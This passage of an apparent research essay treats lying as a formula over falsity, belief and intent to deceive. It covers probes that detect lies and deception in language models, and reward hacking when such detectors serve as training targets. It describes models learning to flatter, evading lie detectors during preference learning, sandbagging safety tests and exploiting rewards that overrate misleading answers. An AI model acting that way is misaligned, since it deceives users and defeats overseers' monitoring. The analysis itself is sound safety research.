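The third rule has exceptions. People's averages are above 4 for exactly the four stories in which the speaker believes the statement is false, so this rule starts from B alone:

B AND NOT (fiction OR joke OR game OR acting)

The table shows how each rule classifies the eight combinations, with a cut-off of 4.1 for the weighted rule. An average above 4 counts as a human verdict of "lie".

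| Elements present | People's average | All three | Weighted | With exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F, B, D | 6.96 | lie | lie (6.61) | lie |
| B, D | 5.16 | not a lie (disagrees) | lie (5.61) | lie |
| F, B | 4.70 | not a lie (disagrees) | lie (5.13) | lie |
| B | 4.61 | not a lie (disagrees) | lie (4.13) | lie |
| F, D | 3.66 | not a lie | not a lie (4.04) | not a lie |
| D | 3.48 | not a lie | not a lie (3.04) | not a lie |
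| F | 2.97 | not a lie | not a lie (2.56) | not a lie |
| None | 1.06 | not a lie | not a lie (1.56) | not a lie |

The strict rule misses three of the four stories that people leaned towards calling lies. The weighted rule gets all eight right, but only because its cut-off falls in the narrow gap between the fan's 4.13 and the pool player's 4.04. With that cut-off, F and D never change the verdict, so the weighted rule gives the same verdicts as B alone. Its weights are more useful for predicting how good an example of a lie people will consider a story to be.

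The four fitted numbers match the eight average scores fairly well, explaining 93% of the variance, though four numbers fitted to eight scores should come close. The largest errors concern falsity. Making the statement false raises the score by 1.91 when neither of the other two elements is present and by 1.80 when both are, but by only 0.09 when only B is present and 0.18 when only D is. People may combine the elements this unevenly, or the stories may differ in other ways that affect the scores.

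### Whether a lie has to be false

In *The Truth about Lying*, Turri and Turri make that second objection to Coleman and Kay's stories and test the role of falsity with more closely matched stories. In their main story, federal agents ask Jacob where his friend Mary is. He thinks she is at her brother's house, so to mislead them he says she is at the grocery store, but she actually is at the grocery store.

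When people could only answer yes or no, about 78% said Jacob had lied or had not told the truth. In a second experiment, people could also say he had tried to lie but failed, and 88% chose this option. Only 5% said he had succeeded in lying. In a third, 10% said he "actually did lie" when the alternative was that he "only thinks he lied". Turri and Turri concluded that a lie has to be false, and that people in the first experiment had called Jacob a liar because they had no better way to express what he had tried to do.

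Alex Wiegmann, Jana Samland and Michael Waldmann replied in 2016 that the wording of the options had produced this result. Adha reports that they added a reminder to both options that Jacob's statement had turned out to be true. With this wording, 81% said that he had actually lied. The figure was 58% when the researchers had first drawn attention to the truth of the statement.

The share of people who call Jacob's remark a lie thus ranges from 5% to 81%, depending on the question. A developer who wants to monitor a model can probably leave F out anyway. If a model tells users something that it represents as false, the developer should want to know, even if the statement is correct.

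This choice follows English usage better than usage in some other languages. In Adha (2020), in *Indonesians do not believe in lying*, 102 Indonesian speakers gave the nurse's honest mistake an average of 4.59 but the sports fan only 1.63. Adha's dissertation collects averages for eight groups, all based on versions of the same stories. If a lie is any story with an average above 4, the shortest formulas that fit these averages are as follows. (The formulas are a new calculation, not Adha's.)

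| Group | Formula |
|---|---|
| American English, Meccan Arabic | B |
| Hungarian, Russian | B AND (F OR D) |
| Indonesian | F |
| Mandarin Chinese | F OR (B AND D) |
| Ecuadorian Spanish | F OR B OR D |
| Madrid Spanish | B OR (D AND NOT F) |

No group's averages fit the rule that requires all three. The exact formulas are not very reliable, because several averages are close to 4 and the odd formula for Madrid depends on a score of 4.12 for Mary's story. The difference between English and Indonesian is much clearer. The method used above gives F, B and D weights of 1.0, 2.6 and 1.5 in English but 3.1, 0.7 and 1.4 in Indonesian.

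Like the nurse, language models often state falsehoods that they don't represent as false. Most English speakers would call this a mistake. Mandarin speakers rated the nurse 5.44, so a detector built on the English concept might miss statements that Chinese users consider lies. However, some Indonesian respondents thought the nurse had pretended to know the answer, so people in different places may have interpreted the story differently, as well as the word "lie".

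### Misleading people with the truth

Mary tells her boyfriend nothing false, but she wants him to conclude that she hasn't seen her ex. English speakers gave her an average rating of 3.48, slightly toward "not a lie". In another study that Adha describes, Tom has homework in three subjects, but when his mother asks what his homework is, he mentions only English. 78% of participants agreed that he had lied.

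Tom and Mary have the same values for all three elements, since each says something true and believes it but intends to deceive. This is a collision, so any rule over F, B and D that classifies Tom as a liar must also classify Mary as one. Perhaps Tom's answer sounds like a complete list, so that leaving something out makes it false. A feature for "implies something the speaker believes is false" wouldn't separate the two either, because both do that.

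Other studies of misleading statements also produced conflicting results. In one, people did not regard 11 of 15 such statements as lies, while another found that people could see them as lies. A later experiment with 222 English speakers may explain the difference, since people were more likely to call a misleading statement a lie when the story made the intention to deceive explicit.

A developer doesn't have to settle what "lying" means. Misleading can have its own formula, D AND NOT B, and a policy against deception can cover both lying and misleading.

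### Fiction, jokes, games and acting

According to Viebahn's *What does it take to tell a lie?*, it is widely accepted that lying requires asserting something one doesn't believe. An actor who says "I am the Prince of Denmark" doesn't believe it, but he isn't asserting it. The exceptions in the third rule are an attempt to cover the situations in which people speak without asserting anything.

The table applies the three rules to Jacob, Tom and five invented cases. The invented cases have no survey results, so the last column gives the likely answer.

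| Case | Elements | All three | Weighted | With exceptions | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob accidentally tells the agents the truth | B, D | not a lie | lie | lie | 5–81% say lie |
| Tom mentions only his English homework | D | not a lie | not a lie | not a lie | 78% say lie |
| An actor says he is the Prince of Denmark | F, B | not a lie | lie | not a lie | probably not a lie |
| A poker player with four kings says "I've got nothing" | F, B, D | lie | lie | not a lie | probably divided |
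| Someone says "Nice job, genius" after an accident | F, B | not a lie | lie | lie, unless sarcasm counts as a joke | probably not a lie |
| A student denies cheating to a teacher who watched him do it and whom he doesn't expect to believe him | F, B | not a lie | lie | lie | probably a lie |
| A fraudster poses as a bank clerk and invents a problem with an account | F, B, D | lie | lie | not a lie, if posing counts as acting | almost certainly a lie |

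The strict rule doesn't count the actor as lying, and needs no exception for him, because he doesn't intend to deceive anyone. But it also doesn't count the student's denial as a lie. Philosophers call this kind of denial a bald-faced lie, and they disagree about whether it is a lie at all. The weighted rule gives the actor and the polite dinner guest the same score, 5.13, so it has to classify them the same way.

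The exceptions help with the actor but create a loophole for the fraudster. To close it, the exception has to require that the listener knows it is an act, which involves a relation between two people. A shorter repair replaces the whole list with one positive condition:

B AND asserted

The philosophers Thomas Carson and Jennifer Saul similarly define lying as something that happens only in a context where the speaker guarantees that what they say is true. This handles the actor, the sarcastic remark and the fraudster. It doesn't settle the poker game, because players may disagree about whether remarks at the table carry any guarantee. Hart might also have objected that using "asserted" as a feature could just hide the list of exceptions inside it.

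### Finding a feature for truth

A language model can't check a statement against the world while it reads, so a truth probe can show only whether the model represents the statement as true. The probe's score is the model's best estimate of F when someone else is speaking, but it is evidence about B when the model is speaking.

Early truth probes had trouble with the word "not". Researchers trained them on statements such as "Paris is in France" and found that they often failed on "Paris is not in France". Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler explained this in *Truth Is Universal* (2024). They found that truth affects activations along two directions, a general one, g, and another, q, that reverses for negated statements. Put simply, the part of the activation that depends on truth is

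τg + τpq

where τ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns the direction g + q. Its score for a negated statement is then

(g + q)·(τg − τq) = τ(‖g‖² − ‖q‖²)

If q is longer than g, the probe scores false negated statements above true ones. Training on both affirmative and negated statements makes it possible to separate g from q. With this method, Bürger and colleagues distinguished true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy.

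Later work shows that the problem depends on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), a probe trained on simple affirmative factual statements was nearly perfect on such statements from layer 4. On negated statements, it labelled almost all true ones false and false ones true in layers 4 to 10, but worked well in the middle layers.

This is likely because the truth of such a statement is an XOR of two features, whether the city is in the country and whether the sentence contains "not". The model therefore has to combine them before a linear probe can detect the result.

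The model's training matters too. *Represented but misread* (2026) trained probes on simple statements and applied them to negated ones, such as a claim that a city is not in a given country. It measured the gap between the average scores of true and false statements in standard deviations. In the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions, the gaps were −1.28 and −1.43, so false statements scored higher than true ones. The probes' scores reflected whether the city and country belonged together, regardless of the "not". After fine-tuning on example answers, the gaps rose to 0.69 and 3.05.

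*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) also suggests that success with negation depends more on the model than on the type of probe. However, any AUC above 0.5 counted as success, which is a low standard for a detector.

A usable truth feature therefore exists for short factual statements, at least in the middle layers of some fine-tuned models. A developer should include negated statements in the probe's training data and test the probe at several layers and in long conversations, where such probes can reverse.

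### Finding features for belief and intention

A low score from a truth probe doesn't establish that the model disbelieves what it has just said. In the Apertus base model, probes could read the truth of every negated statement from the activations, but the model's own answers tended to be the wrong way round. A detector that equated the probe's score with belief would classify those answers as lies. It seems more likely that the model had the information and failed to use it.

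Detecting other people's lies requires a feature for what the speaker believes. Zhu, Zhang and Wang found some evidence of one in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024). They trained probes to read whether a character in a short story would believe a statement, separately from whether the statement was true in the story. Such a feature could distinguish the nurse from Moe, but results from simple stories may not carry over to something as complex as a business negotiation.

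Deception probes are the closest parts for intention. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues trained two on Llama 3.3 70B for *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), one on pairs of instructions to be honest or dishonest and the other on answers in simple role-play scenarios. They tested the probes on more realistic behaviour, such as hiding insider trading and deliberately doing badly on safety tests, and found AUCs between 0.96 and 0.999. With a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat, their probe detected 95–99% of the deceptive answers. They still considered this too weak for a robust defence.

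The 1% figure comes from chat unrelated to deception, so it doesn't show how often the probe would flag a novelist's dialogue. That rate could be much higher. In the GAVEL experiments, one detector flagged harmless conversations much more often when they were on closely related topics. Deception probes also don't fit the third rule well, because lies told in character count as deception in the role-play scenarios. To exempt acting, someone would have to relabel these examples or add a separate feature for the exception.

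*Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues), from later in 2025, is a harder test, with 72,863 lies and honest answers from four open models. The lies differ in why the model lied and what kind of belief the lie was about. The three detection methods tested, which included probes, consistently missed some types of lie, especially when the transcript alone wasn't enough to tell whether the model had lied.

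Even labelling such cases is difficult. Lewis Smith, Bilal Chughtai and Neel Nanda argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as honest or deceptive. To assign values for B and D to a model's answer, researchers have to know what the model believed and intended, which is what the detector is supposed to reveal.

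So there is reasonable evidence for a truth feature and some evidence for a belief feature. Deception probes work well on some tests, but nobody has clearly separated the intention to deceive from everything else these probes may detect. To handle the exceptions, a developer would need to train and test a feature for whether the model is asserting something.

### Joining the parts or training one probe

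Nobody appears to have combined features for falsity, belief and intention with a logical rule and compared the result with a single probe for lying. The three composed detectors described earlier don't provide this comparison. For now, the single probe is better supported, because only its detection rates are known.

The composed rule could still specify which combinations of elements count as lying, which the single probe can't easily do. Suppose a developer trains a probe on plain lies like Moe's, where all three elements are present, and plain truths like John's, where none is. These examples show how to classify only two of the eight combinations, so they fit 2⁶ = 64 different rules, including F alone, B alone and D alone. The probe could score perfectly in training and still classify honest mistakes as lies. The parts of a composed rule can also learn the wrong thing.

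Researchers could find out what such a probe has learned by adapting Coleman and Kay's method to a model's own statements. They could give the model a document with a plausible error and ask about the contents, to make it say something false without believing it false. They could also ask it for an example of a false sentence, to make it say something it represents as false without intending to deceive. With many examples of all eight combinations of F, B and D, they could calculate the weight of each from the probe's scores, just as the weights for people came from the stories.

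If B had the largest weight, the probe would be close to the English concept of a lie, but if F did, it would mostly detect mistakes. The researchers should run the same test on a composed rule, and repeat it with stories, jokes and poker games. If the single probe flagged many of these, adding "AND asserted" to its output might work better than building the whole concept from separate parts.

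## Using a composed concept as a training target

A developer who has a rule for lying, such as "believes a statement is false AND asserts it", could use the rule to train a model as well as to monitor one. But training makes high-scoring outputs more common, including those that the rule scores highly by mistake.

### When one answer in a hundred is a mistake

Suppose a rule scores a model's answers for honesty. 99% of the model's ordinary answers are honest, and 1% are misleading answers that the rule wrongly scores as honest. A developer has the model write 1,000 answers to each question and keeps the one with the highest score (best-of-N sampling). If honest and misleading answers tend to score the same, the chosen answer is still misleading only 1% of the time.

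But misleading answers may tend to score higher. The rule might reward confidence, for instance, and a made-up answer can sound more confident than an honest one. Let the scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, and let the average be 0 for honest answers and 2 for misleading ones. The chance that an answer with score s is misleading is then

1 / (1 + 99 exp(2 − 2s))

This is about 0.1% for a score of 0, 7% for a score of 2 and 80% for a score of 4. Averaging over the scores that the best candidate is likely to have gives the chance that the chosen answer is misleading:

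| Candidates per question | Same average score | Misleading answers average 1 higher | Misleading answers average 2 higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 1% | 3% | 7% |
| 100 | 1% | 8% | 27% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 15% | 65% |

The same rule, with the same 1% error rate on ordinary answers, can therefore select a misleading answer about two times in three.

With 1,000 candidates, the chosen answer has about a 63% chance of coming from the top 0.1% of the score range, where an ordinary test set has hardly any answers. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whether or Where?* that standard tests of scoring models average over the whole range, so they can miss a fault at the top.

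Wrong outputs don't even need a higher average score. If both kinds of score follow bell curves, wrong outputs eventually win when their scores are more spread out, according to Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*. They estimate the number of candidates at which the best wrong output catches up with the best right one:

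n* = exp[(difference in averages)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)]

If right outputs average 2 points higher than wrong ones, and the standard deviation is 1 for right outputs and 1.5 for wrong ones, n* is exp(8), or about 3,000. This is a rough guide, partly because it ignores how rare the wrong outputs are.

It is less clear how often this happens in practice. Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of tasks and learned scoring models. Choosing from more candidates made the results worse in few of them, all of which involved writing code. But they had only 32 outputs per question, so their results can't show what would happen with 1,000.

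### From choosing outputs to changing the model

In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, each output receives a reward, and training makes highly rewarded outputs more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The ideal result then follows a standard formula:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

A smaller β means a weaker penalty and a larger change. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs:

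| Output | Original probability | Acceptability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The reward looks sensible at first, since A is more acceptable than B and also gets more reward. The problem is C, which is rare and has the highest reward but the lowest acceptability. Putting these numbers into the formula shows what happens as the penalty weakens:

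| β | Probability of C | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 2% | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 4% | 0.82 |
| 0.01 | 23% | 0.78 |
| 0.005 | 69% | 0.55 |

Some training improves the model, but too much makes it worse than it was before training. The average reward rises throughout, so a developer who watches only the reward won't notice the decline.

A strict yes-or-no formula avoids part of this problem. Every approved output gets the same reward, so training doesn't favor the wrongly approved outputs over the good ones. Mistakes can still become more common, though. If the formula approves only 10% of ordinary outputs and a tenth of those are mistakes, strong training raises the share of mistakes from 1% of all outputs to nearly 10%. Developers also train models for other qualities, such as pleasing users, and those rewards then affect which of the approved outputs become common. For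 example, if users prefer flattery that the formula fails to reject, the model will learn to flatter them.

A good test score is therefore weak evidence that a rule is fit for training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) notes that the outputs in benchmarks may differ greatly from those a model produces during training. In experiments for *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), reward models' accuracy on one benchmark was negatively correlated with how much they improved the language model. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* that a detector's accuracy before training was a poor guide to its value as a training signal, and that random errors did less harm than systematic ones.

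### Concepts that fit the same examples

In 2001 Bill Hibbard proposed that machines should learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, and that advanced AI should then have the goal of producing it. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied in *Magical Categories* (2008) that such an AI might fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. Hibbard thought this absurd because, in his view, a superintelligent system could surely tell a smiley face from a smile.

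Yudkowsky answered that telling two things apart is different from knowing which of them people want. Suppose the training examples are smiles, frowns, cats and boats. The concept "smile" fits all the labels, and so does "smile or molecular smiley face". Yudkowsky describes the examples as a shadow of the intended concept, and many other concepts cast the same shadow. The 4,096 rules that fit 20 labelled cases pose the same problem, but choosing the wrong concept matters more here.

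New cases can also raise considerations that never affected the old labels. In Yudkowsky's example, a machine can't learn from pictures of living and dead people in ancient Greece whether switching off life support is murder, because nobody who labelled the pictures had to think about that question.

Current language models weaken one part of this argument, because they were trained on far more than a few labelled pictures and can easily explain why a molecular smiley face isn't a happy person. But training optimises the score, regardless of what else the model has learned. A model that can recognise a chart with a distorted scale as misleading may still produce such charts if its reward comes from a rule that checks only for false assertions.

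Even a perfect detector can be a bad training target. Yudkowsky notes that an AI with a flawless concept of a smile could force people's faces into permanent smiles. Similarly, a model trained only to avoid lying could get a perfect score by never asserting anything, which would make it truly free of lies but useless.

### Pointing at a concept that already exists

A developer might avoid these problems by using a concept that the AI has learned for itself. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Wentworth proposes pointing an AI's search for plans at one of its own concepts. This would remove the risk that training produces an AI with a goal other than the intended one, but someone would still have to choose the right concept.

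Steven Byrnes made a related proposal in 2023 for a future AI that learns somewhat like a brain. Its developers would find the activations that go with a concept such as "human flourishing" and edit the system to value that concept highly. Byrnes thought the target had to be a single concept rather than a complicated thought with several steps. If he was right, a composed concept would be the wrong kind of target, at least until the system had formed a single concept for the whole combination.

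Both proposals need the model to have the right concept. One reason to expect this is the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that the world is organised in a way that leads very different minds to many of the same concepts. For example, predicting how a gas behaves requires its temperature but not the position of every molecule, so good predictors will tend to arrive at something like temperature. Similarly, knowing whether a person is honest helps to predict what they say and whether others trust them, so a network trained to predict text may well learn to represent honesty. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Features as Rewards* that models should learn the hidden variables behind their data.

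The argument is much stronger for temperature than for values. Yudkowsky calls the intended concept of a smile an "unnatural category" because its boundary depends on what people care about and not only on how the world is organised. People also draw such boundaries in different places. English and Indonesian speakers disagree about whether an honest mistake is a lie, so a model trained on both languages could reasonably have two concepts of lying. A concept that matches people's judgements in ordinary cases may also differ from them in the strange cases that a powerful planner would produce.

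Commenters on Wentworth's post raised a different objection, that an AI may have no general search process to redirect. A chess program searches for good moves using shortcuts that estimate who is winning. If its goal were changed to keeping as many pawns as possible, many of those shortcuts would be useless. Wentworth replied that some shortcuts depend on the environment rather than the goal. In a maze, for instance, straight-line distance is a helpful guide to any destination.

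Byrnes has since become more doubtful about his plan. In his review *My AGI safety research* (2025), he says the plan fits badly with an AI that keeps learning, because the concept may change after developers have made it the system's target. He thinks the plan has severe problems that may or may not be solvable. Even if developers found a single concept and didn't have to assemble a formula, they would still have to check what the concept means in new cases.

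### Experiments with features as rewards

Developers can already use features as rewards in ordinary training. Prasad and colleagues, at Goodfire, used probes to reduce false claims by Gemma 3 12B. One pair of probes found claims that were probably false. The model then had to keep, retract or correct each one, and other probes scored its retractions and corrections. The reward was

legibility × relevance × probe score

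The three parts are multiplied, so one very low part makes the whole product low, as with GAVEL's combined scores. Only one part came from a probe; the base model judged the other two, legibility and relevance, in words.

The complete system reduced false claims by 58%, but only 10 of those percentage points came from the trained model's own answers. Another 35 came from inserting corrections into the text, which made the rest of the answer more accurate, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. The same monitoring and inserted corrections reduced the original model's false claims by about 31% without the additional training.

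The model's answers contained an average of 63.4 checkable claims before any corrections were inserted, compared with 63.6 for the original model, so it didn't achieve this result by saying less. Its scores on standard tests barely changed. The probes cost about $3,800 to run for 300 training steps, while the researchers estimated that a stronger model with web search would have cost about $344,000. However, they measured success with much the same grading system that had produced the labels for the probes, so the probes and the evaluation could share mistakes.

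Honesty towards users is harder to reward. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, used a probe to help label training data. A truthful answer earned 1 point, a detected lie lost 1 and an undetected lie earned 2, to represent reviewers who prefer a pleasant lie if they don't notice it. Training on fixed pairs of answers kept deception below 25% at realistic detection rates. When the model learned from its own new answers, it became honest if the probe caught enough lies or the penalty for moving away from the original model was high enough. Under other conditions, training made the probe less reliable at detecting lies.

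Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, used features to correct an existing reward instead of replacing it:

new reward = old reward − λ × feature score

Here λ sets how strongly training discourages the feature, and reversing the sign encourages it. The experiments started with a public data set that, among other things, taught models to comply with harmful requests. Of the methods tested, only this one fairly consistently made models with 7 to 70 billion parameters refuse more harmful requests without also refusing more harmless ones.

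Other behaviours were harder to separate. When the researchers discouraged one kind of formatting, such as bold text, models often used less of the other kinds too. SAE features caused fewer of these side effects than ordinary probes but also had a weaker effect on the intended target, perhaps because feature splitting had divided that target among several units. Sycophancy changed little. Raising λ only returned it to roughly its level before this stage of training, and very high values made the model less accurate without reducing sycophancy further. The correction was limited because the data contained few examples that distinguished sycophantic answers from others.

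None of these experiments used a logical formula with exceptions as the reward. They show that features can provide a useful training signal, at least for false claims and refusals, but not whether combining them with AND, OR and NOT would help.

### Probes, judged cases and written principles

A developer who needs a target has alternatives to a formula. Researchers haven't compared them all on the same value, so the ratings below are judgements based on separate studies:

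| Target | New cases | Readability | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composed formula | Covers only differences that its features represent | Good if the formula is short | Edit a clause, or retrain a faulty part |
| Single probe | Good if they resemble the training examples | Poor | Add examples and retrain |
| Library of judged cases | Good near a stored case, unreliable elsewhere | Good for the cases, poor for the similarity measure | Add or relabel a case |
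| Written principles | Potentially broad, if the judge understands them | Good for the text, less so for how the judge applies it | Edit a sentence and recheck the verdicts |

The advantage of written principles is clearest in new cases. "Don't give people a false impression" applies to a distorted chart even if nobody thought of charts when writing it. A formula for lying misses the chart unless someone adds a feature for misleading images, and a library of cases misses it unless a stored case is similar enough. In constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model compares possible answers against written principles, and its judgements become the training signal.

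The judge can still be wrong, and training will favour outputs that it overrates, just as it does with a formula. Prasad and colleagues compared probes with a judge, though the judge wasn't given detailed principles. They asked Gemma 3 12B to rate its own corrections from 1 to 10 and chose the best of 256 by this rating. Choosing by the probes' scores instead gave a success rate nearly 15 percentage points higher, so the model's activations evidently contained information that was missing from its ratings. But the probes were trained on a stronger model's labels, while Gemma had only instructions, and current models are far better judges than Gemma 3 12B.

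A rule can also be deceptively easy to correct. Changing "Don't deceive people" to "Don't deceive people unless they have agreed to it" takes seconds but may affect thousands of verdicts on games, surprise parties and medical trials. Correcting a library has more local effects if similarity falls quickly with distance. The probe is the hardest to correct deliberately, because adding examples of games to its training data may not teach it why games are different.

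For most values, written principles with a capable judge seem like the best target to start with, along with a library of difficult cases that show how to apply them. A probe is useful when the training signal has to take little compute or when the activations contain information that the judge misses. A formula fits best where people have already agreed on explicit conditions, as in a law or a platform's policy.

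### A formula as a readable check

Formulas and weighted sums of features are also useful for examining other training signals. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built a reward model that computes

reward = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ

where each z is the activity of an SAE unit and each w is its learned weight. A reviewer can see which units raised the reward for an answer. One of them responded to ethical considerations such as privacy and respect. When the researchers edited the weights of units related to safety, scores changed substantially on the intended data and very little elsewhere. *SparseRM* (2025) also trains a small reward model on features taken from an SAE.

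Bhalla and colleagues used SAE features to inspect training data before using it. They grouped related features and measured which groups were more active in the preferred answers than in the rejected ones. These differences explained about 90% of the variation in which groups became more active after training. They also led the researchers to discover that the data rewarded compliance with unsafe requests. A developer could search the same data with a formula such as "harmful request AND compliance AND NOT fiction" and read the examples it finds. A mistake in the formula would then waste the developer's time but wouldn't train a model to repeat it.

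A developer can also use a formula to check a finished model's outputs, if they kept that formula out of the training. In the earlier example, the process that picks the best of 1,000 answers chooses a misleading one 65% of the time. Suppose a separate formula catches 80% of those misleading answers and never flags an honest one. It would flag 52% of the chosen answers, so the developer would quickly see that something had gone wrong. Of the answers that pass, 27% would still be misleading, so the developer should fix the original rule instead of relying on the check to filter out its mistakes.

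The 80% figure holds only if the formula and the original rule don't tend to miss the same answers. They may do so if both depend on the same "believes that it is false" feature. It would be safer to build the check from different features, or to have people review a random sample of the answers that pass.
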